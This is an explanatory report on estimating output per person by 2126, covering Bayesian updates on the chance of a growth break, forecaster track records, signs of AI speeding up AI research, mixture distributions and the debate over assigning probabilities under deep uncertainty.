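The most common argument against a break is that growth at the frontier has been steady since about 1900. Bayes's rule shows how much weight this argument deserves. Suppose that in 1900 two hypotheses were equally likely: that no break can happen, and that a break has a 1 per cent chance of arriving in any year.

If no break is possible, 125 years without one were certain. If the chance is 1 per cent a year, the probability of such a run is 0.99^125, or 0.285. The updated probability of the 1 per cent hypothesis is therefore

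0.285 / (1 + 0.285) = 22 per cent

If a break has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, as that hypothesis holds, the probability of one over the next century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. Multiplying this by the hypothesis's own probability of 22 per cent gives a 14 per cent chance of a break by 2126.

Both starting assumptions are guesses, so the table varies them. Each entry is the chance of a break in the next century, given 125 years without one.

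| Chance of a break per year, if one is possible | Starting odds 10% that a break is possible | Starting odds 50% | Starting odds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| 0.5% | 2.2% | 14% | 33% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 14% | 46% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 6% | 36% |
| 5% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

The entries in each column rise and then fall. The quiet years nearly rule out frequent breaks, because one would probably have happened by now. They are only weak evidence against very rare breaks, but a break in the next century would then be unlikely. With even starting odds, no yearly rate gives more than about a 15 per cent chance of a break in that century.

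The estimated chance of an extreme break in the next century depends more on the prior probability that such a break is possible than on its assumed annual rate. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, raising the prior from 10 to 90 per cent raises the estimate from 2 to 46 per cent. The prior has to come from outside the 125-year record, for example from the count of past growth modes or an argument from growth theory, so two people who agree on all the data can differ by a factor of more than twenty.

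The calculation also assumes that a break was equally likely in 1910 and 2025. Someone who thinks a break needs machines able to do nearly all human work could fairly object that no such machines existed in those years. We can add this view as a third hypothesis, with a 50 per cent chance of a break in the coming century, and give all three a starting probability of one third. The quiet years were certain under both this hypothesis and "no break possible", so they don't favour either over the other. After updating, those two have a probability of 44 per cent each and the 1 per cent hypothesis has 12 per cent. The chance of a break by 2126 is then 30 per cent, more than twice the earlier answer.

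Most of that 30 per cent comes from a hypothesis that past growth figures could not have provided evidence against. It will become testable if the machines arrive. If the hypothesis implies a 5 per cent chance of a break each year after that, twenty years without one would cut its odds to about a third of what they were.

### Forecasters who have already been scored

Nobody can score forecasts for 2126 yet, so researchers have tried to use short-range accuracy as a stand-in for long-range accuracy. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts on 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about whether humanity would survive the century. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the predictions on the 38 questions with known answers.

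The forecasters underestimated AI. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent. The superforecasters also gave probabilities of 7 to 20 per cent to the scores that language models achieved on three standard tests, while the experts gave 21 to 44 per cent.

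Multiplying the experts' advantage across the four questions makes the results about 65 times more likely under their forecasts than under the superforecasters'. That would be very strong evidence for the experts if the questions were independent, but faster AI progress than almost anyone expected drove all four results. Treating them as one question gives a ratio of perhaps between 2 and 4, which justifies trusting the experts somewhat more on AI but not ignoring the superforecasters on other topics.

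On physical technology, the same people erred in the other direction, expecting too much progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air that year was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. Earlier technology forecasts were also more accurate about information processing than about physical effects. Claims about 2126 that rely on fast AI progress have therefore gained some support since 2022, while claims that rely on building new kinds of industrial plant quickly have lost some.

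Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was a good deal more accurate and possibly beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

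Short tests like these favour people who expect things to stay the same. If a break has a 1 per cent chance of arriving each year, a forecaster who always rules it out will have a perfect record over three years 97 per cent of the time. Unsurprisingly, the institute found no relation between accuracy on the scored questions and beliefs about risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter of the forecasters were as worried as the rest. The next large batch of questions falls due in 2030. It will cover eight years instead of three and include measures closer to the economy, such as the share of adults in work in rich countries.

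### When one input speeds up

By late 2026, the clearest candidate for an early sign of an extreme break was in the AI industry. Companies begin training a language model with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss as a basis for shared safety standards.

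Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models, which the company had tested on the same sample of its own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If AI is helping to build better AI, the start of a feedback loop should look roughly like this.

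There are more ordinary explanations. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of research gains at once. As a rough check, spreading the whole fall since early 2024 evenly over the period to November 2026 gives about 0.06 a year, about 2.7 times the old rate. On that reading, the delay explains most of the apparent sevenfold jump, but not all of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

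A larger problem is that loss and ability have not moved together. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, while the models became far more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a capability index as 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), makes the same point about what loss leaves out.

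In 2026, the loss broke its trend, but two broad capability indices did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesize that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer answers.

Those indices had sped up earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its capability index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that benchmark progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold since that month. METR had no decisive evidence of the cause but thought AI was probably responsible for much of the speed-up.

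In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, the blogger notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's progress was roughly steady before and after. If AI were speeding up its own development, the industry should by now be moving four times as fast as in 2023, and it isn't. The blogger suspects that both companies got the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic got it later.

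These explanations fit 2026 about equally well but predict different results for 2027. If the gain happened once, Anthropic's index should keep its new slope. If the acceleration compounds, the slope should steepen again within a year or so. A forecaster who had called the gain a one-off should take one more doubling seriously, though it would not prove that output will explode.

Even a lasting acceleration in AI could leave output growth almost unchanged for years. So far the biggest changes are in narrow measures inside AI companies, and broader measures have changed much less.

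| Quantity | Change |
|---|---|
| Rate of fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, since February 2026 | 7.1 times faster |
| Code that Anthropic's contributors merge per day, compared with before AI | 8 times more |
| What an Anthropic researcher gets done with coding agents | more than 2 times, by one estimate |
| Progress on Anthropic's capability index, since October 2025 | 1.9 times faster |
| US productivity growth, July 2026 | no break |

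Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, derives the third row from the eightfold rise in code, using standard economic assumptions. The rows come from different companies and dates, so they do not measure successive stages of one process. But economists would expect smaller effects on broader measures. When code takes less effort to write, people write more of it, including code of little value, and research still needs experiments, computers and judgement.

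Fast growth in AI can add little to growth in national output while AI's share of income is small, because an input adds roughly its share of income times its own growth rate. If AI services earned 2 per cent of income and grew by 20 per cent a year, they would add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. At 40 per cent a year, they would add 0.8. This calculation leaves out any benefit users get beyond what they pay, but other inputs that grow slowly limit how much one fast-growing input can raise output.

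A faster-growing input can break the growth trend only if its share of income also rises, which is why Nordhaus looked for information capital to become a larger share of total capital. If AI's growth doubled and its share rose from 2 to 20 per cent, it would add 8 points to economic growth, enough to raise a 2 per cent rate to about 10. Forecasters who want early warning should therefore watch AI's share of income and spending, along with productivity figures, more closely than loss curves.

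## Combining the estimates into one range

The methods described so far give very different growth factors for output per person by 2126. Steady growth gives a factor of about 7. If ideas keep getting harder to find and machines don't replace human researchers, the factor is under 2, while a shift to a faster growth mode could push it into the hundreds. Because no method supports the average of these figures, a forecaster can treat them as competing scenarios, only one of which will happen, and give each a probability. Statisticians call the combined distribution a mixture.

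To build a mixture, the forecaster lists the regimes and gives each a weight, a reason for that weight, and a range of outcomes. The forecaster then removes outcomes that physics rules out and reports several percentiles of the result.

### Choosing the weights

The example below is for output per person in 2126 compared with today.

| Regime | Weight | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 10% | 1 |
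| Steady growth | 75% | median 7.2, with two-thirds of outcomes between about 3 and 19 |
| A break to much faster growth | 15% | 1,000 |

Several methods give a roughly 15 per cent chance of a break. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 30 per cent, given sufficiently advanced AI, so someone who gives such AI an even chance of arriving in time would estimate 15 per cent. Counting past growth modes in doublings gave 9 to 26 per cent, and the Bayesian calculation from 125 quiet years gave 14 per cent with even starting odds. This agreement is weak evidence, because other reasonable assumptions would change each estimate a lot. Someone who shares Patel's or Kokotajlo's view of how soon AI will match the best human researchers would start nearer 30 per cent.

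Stagnation gets 10 per cent because a falling number of researchers could slow growth severely. Even then, Jones's arithmetic gives a factor of 1.7 or more, so a factor of 1 also requires wars, disasters or bad government to cancel the remaining growth. Steady growth gets the remaining 75 per cent, and its spread is taken from Müller and colleagues' statistical interval.

The steady-growth and stagnation regimes overlap slightly. The steady-growth distribution already gives about a 9 per cent chance of a factor below 2, so the example counts some slow futures twice. A forecaster could correct for this by trimming the bottom of the steady-growth range or giving stagnation a little less weight.

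### Reading off the percentiles

If 100 futures matching the weights are ranked from poorest to richest, the ten stagnant ones fall near the bottom and the fifteen breaks at the top. The overall median is therefore among the steady futures, slightly above their own median, at a factor of 7.8. The 95th future is a break, so the 95th percentile is 1,000.

The mean is the sum of each regime's mean times its weight. The steady regime's mean is 11.3, higher than its median because its range stretches further upwards than downwards. The total is

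0.10 × 1 + 0.75 × 11.3 + 0.15 × 1,000 = about 160

The last column of the next table cuts the weight of a break from 15 to 3 per cent and adds the 12 points to steady growth.

| | Steady growth alone | Break at 15% | Break at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 25th percentile | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Median | 7.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 75th percentile | 14 | 21 | 14 |
| 90th percentile | 24 | 1,000 | 27 |
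| 95th percentile | 34 | 1,000 | 48 |
| Mean | 11 | 160 | 40 |

The median hardly moves, so if a forecaster reports only the median, readers can't tell whether the chance of a break is 3 per cent or 15. The mean is too sensitive to the break, which supplies nearly all of it. A mean growth factor of 160 would raise today's $21,900 a year for the average person to $3.5 million, but the mixture gives less than a 1 per cent chance of any outcome within a factor of two of that.

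The right summary depends on how people will use it. Under the Ramsey treatment with η at 1.5, a given percentage loss in 2126 has an average weight of 0.42 in the 15 per cent version and 0.46 in the 3 per cent version, so someone pricing carbon can nearly ignore the argument about breaks. But the stagnation regime accounts for almost a quarter of that weight, although its probability is only a tenth.

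Reporting several percentiles can still mislead, because a small change in the break's weight can move a percentile a lot. The 95th percentile is about 60 when the break has a 4 per cent weight and jumps to 1,000 once the weight passes 5 per cent. Also reporting the chance that growth exceeds a round number, such as a factor of 100, avoids this problem, because that chance rises smoothly with the weight.

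### Cutting off what physics excludes

If GWP per person rose a thousandfold in a world of 10 billion people, GWP would be about 1,200 times today's. That is slightly more than solar panels on all the world's land could support if energy per dollar kept falling at its recent pace, so the example's break is roughly at that ceiling. Lowering the break to 300 reduces the mean from 160 to 54 and the 95th percentile to 300, but does not change the median.

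The single figure for the break is also too precise. A forecaster might replace it with a distribution that puts two-thirds of the cases between roughly 100 and 10,000, and set the ceiling at 1,000. Half of the distribution then lies above the ceiling. Deleting that half and rescaling the rest would wrongly cut the chance of a break from 15 to 8 per cent, because a boom that reaches the ceiling still counts as a break. Those cases should stay in the mixture, with their values set to the ceiling.

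### A combined range in practice

Rennert and colleagues similarly merged Müller and colleagues' statistical forecast with their own survey of economists. They took 2,000 simulated growth paths from the statistical model, dropped the extreme ones, and reweighted the rest to match a target distribution. The experts' weight in that target rose linearly from zero in 2030 to 100 per cent in 2200, where it stayed, so it was about 41 per cent in 2100. The National Academies had recommended this shift, on the grounds that historical data are less informative about growth further in the future. The experts' combined ranges were narrower than the statistical ones, with lower medians.

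This was a clear improvement on the earlier official practice of giving five scenarios equal weight without a rationale. But Rennert and colleagues also dropped one expert whose ranges included events that would end global civilization, saying that such events were outside the survey's scope and stretched the combined range unreasonably. Excluding them may be reasonable for setting a carbon price, but it makes the result unsuitable as a bound on how badly the century could go.

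### When the argument behind a weight is wrong

Every weight rests on an argument that may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes the same point about an election model that gives the incumbent a better than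 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Nobody should be that sure of the result, because the model may be wrong.

One in a thousand is an optimistic figure for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 per cent of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors. Errors in theories and models can be much larger than slips in arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction.

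Forecasts of growth by 2126 have the same weakness. Müller and colleagues' model gives explosive growth a probability of practically zero, but it assumes a single regime. If there is a 20 per cent chance that this assumption fails, and a 30 per cent chance of explosive growth if it does, then the overall chance of explosive growth is about 6 per cent, almost all of it from the possibility that the model is wrong.

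Ord and colleagues consider the objection that doubt could just as well lower an estimate as raise it. They accept this in general, but a tiny probability has far more room to rise than to fall. Doubt has a much smaller effect on a middling weight. Suppose the argument for a weight of 15 per cent has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. The weight drops to 12 per cent if the fallback, the weight used when the argument is wrong, is 5 per cent, and rises to 22.5 per cent if the fallback is 40 per cent.

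Taken too far, such doubt would make any range useless. The shape of the fallback distribution, which applies if the whole scheme is mistaken, matters more than the probability given to it. For example, we can take the version with a 3 per cent break and assume a 20 per cent chance that the scheme is mistaken. In those cases, we keep the median of 7.2 but double the spread on a logarithmic scale, so that two-thirds of outcomes lie between factors of about 1 and 45. The 95th percentile then rises from 48 to about 75, the chance that people end up poorer than today rises from 1.6 to 4.3 per cent, and the overall median stays near 6.5. This range is wider but still informative. If the fallback instead made every factor from 0 to 1,000 equally likely, the 95th percentile would rise to about 870, only because most numbers between 0 and 1,000 are large.

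An estimate is less doubtful when independent arguments support it. If two arguments each have a 20 per cent chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, there is only a 4 per cent chance that both are flawed. Long-run growth forecasts are rarely independent in this way, because many of them use the same early population figures.

Ord and colleagues apply the point to their own correction. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that it was misguided, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise about a hundredfold.

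### Whether such weights mean anything

Some researchers think nobody should attach probabilities to how much will change in a century. Climate scientists have argued about this for more than twenty years, and the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, describes both sides. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider and others held that experts should state probabilities, because officials would otherwise invent their own without any protection against well-known biases. Their opponents replied that where people dispute the models themselves, an expert's probabilities may misrepresent how little anyone knows.

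The practical case for probabilities is that long-term investing, insurance and adaptation to climate change all need a single distribution of future temperatures (Venmans and Carr, 2022). Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025) argue more strongly, in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, that an asset cannot be valued without probabilities, because its value is a weighted average over possible futures. They add that banks can use ordinary financial scenarios without stated probabilities because decades of market data show roughly how unusual each one is. No such record exists for climate scenarios or for a thousandfold rise in output.

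A related argument is that people who refuse to give a number still have to choose. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, points out that engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on before the *Challenger* disaster. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have only rough and contested probabilities to decide with.

Stating the weights also lets other people check the work. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave 14 per cent to rapid AI progress by 2030 and 47 per cent to moderate progress, which leaves 39 per cent for slow progress. Their median growth forecasts, 2.5 per cent overall and 3.5 per cent in the rapid scenario, imply an average of about 2.3 per cent across the other two scenarios. This check is rough because medians don't combine exactly.

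*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) makes the strongest case against combining the estimates into one probability distribution. It defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. It argues that officials then tend to trust whichever distribution suits the values they already hold. The paper also warns against what the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called misplaced concreteness, in this case treating an invented distribution as a fact about the world. The twenty-first century may differ from the twentieth as much as the twentieth did from the nineteenth, so a distribution fitted to the past is a poor basis for policy.

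Their alternative starts from the decision. An analyst takes a proposed policy, searches for futures in which it fails, and looks for a cheap way to guard against them. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) applied this method to economic growth and pollution in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research institute RAND. They used a simple model with 43 adjustable inputs to generate many possible century-long futures. Policies that sped up the fall in pollution by a fixed amount failed in many of these futures, especially for poorer countries and the environment. Policies with targets that later governments could adjust did better. The best of these still failed in a few futures, and only then did the three researchers turn to probabilities, asking how likely those futures would have to be before a rival policy became the better choice.

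This approach avoids a good deal of pointless argument, but both groups admit that it still requires judgement. The RAND study's first assumption was that growth would plausibly average between 0 and 5 per cent a year over the century. At 5 per cent, output per person grows about 130-fold, so the range leaves out the break in the worked example, which in practice gives that future a weight of zero.

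Attempts to find neutral weights have a similar problem. Rebonato and colleagues use two methods. One is maximum entropy, which picks the most spread-out distribution that fits the few facts an analyst is willing to assume. The other draws on economists' opinions, and it gave similar results, although both methods used the same climate model. To apply maximum entropy to growth, an analyst would first have to choose a scale. If we know only that the growth factor lies between 1 and 1,000, spreading the probability evenly over the factor gives a median of about 500, while spreading it evenly over the logarithm gives about 32.

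Both camps can use thresholds, so they are closer than they sound. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 per cent of output and would prevent a loss of 10 per cent if a break came. It is worth buying if the chance of a break is above 10 per cent, so someone who puts that chance at 3 per cent would not buy it, while someone who puts it at 15 per cent would. If it would prevent a loss of 50 per cent, the threshold falls to 2 per cent and both should buy it. A rough weight is enough for decisions with a threshold like this. Setting a price requires stating the weights, and the honest course is to publish the result under several sets of them.

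### Common errors and how they show

The most common error is to present one regime's interval as the whole range. Müller and colleagues' interval runs from 3 to 19, while the middle two-thirds of the mixture with a 15 per cent break runs from about 2 to 50. If the range gives practically no probability to a century unlike the last one, and nobody has argued for zero, the forecaster has left out the other regimes.

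Some writers mistake a physical upper limit for a forecast. The claim that "the economy could grow a thousandfold" may mean only that there is enough sunlight to permit it. One test is to change a physical assumption. If doubling the assumed efficiency of solar panels doubles the predicted size of the economy, the figure is an upper limit.

People also change the measure midway, often by accident. The median forecast for the next hundred years is about sevenfold growth in output per person, slightly more than the 5.8-fold growth of the past hundred. It looks like a dramatic slowdown only next to the growth in GWP, which was 22-fold over the past hundred years. Multiplying the forecast by the expected change in population converts it to GWP. With 10 billion people, sevenfold growth per person is roughly a ninefold rise in GWP. Most of the apparent slowdown comes from population, which nearly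 quadrupled in the past century and will probably grow by only about a fifth in this one.

A subtler mistake is to drop a condition. Davidson's 30 per cent applies if sufficiently advanced AI arrives, so entering it directly into a mixture assumes that such AI will arrive. A reader can spot this mistake by checking whether the forecast has left out an "if" or "given" from the original sentence.
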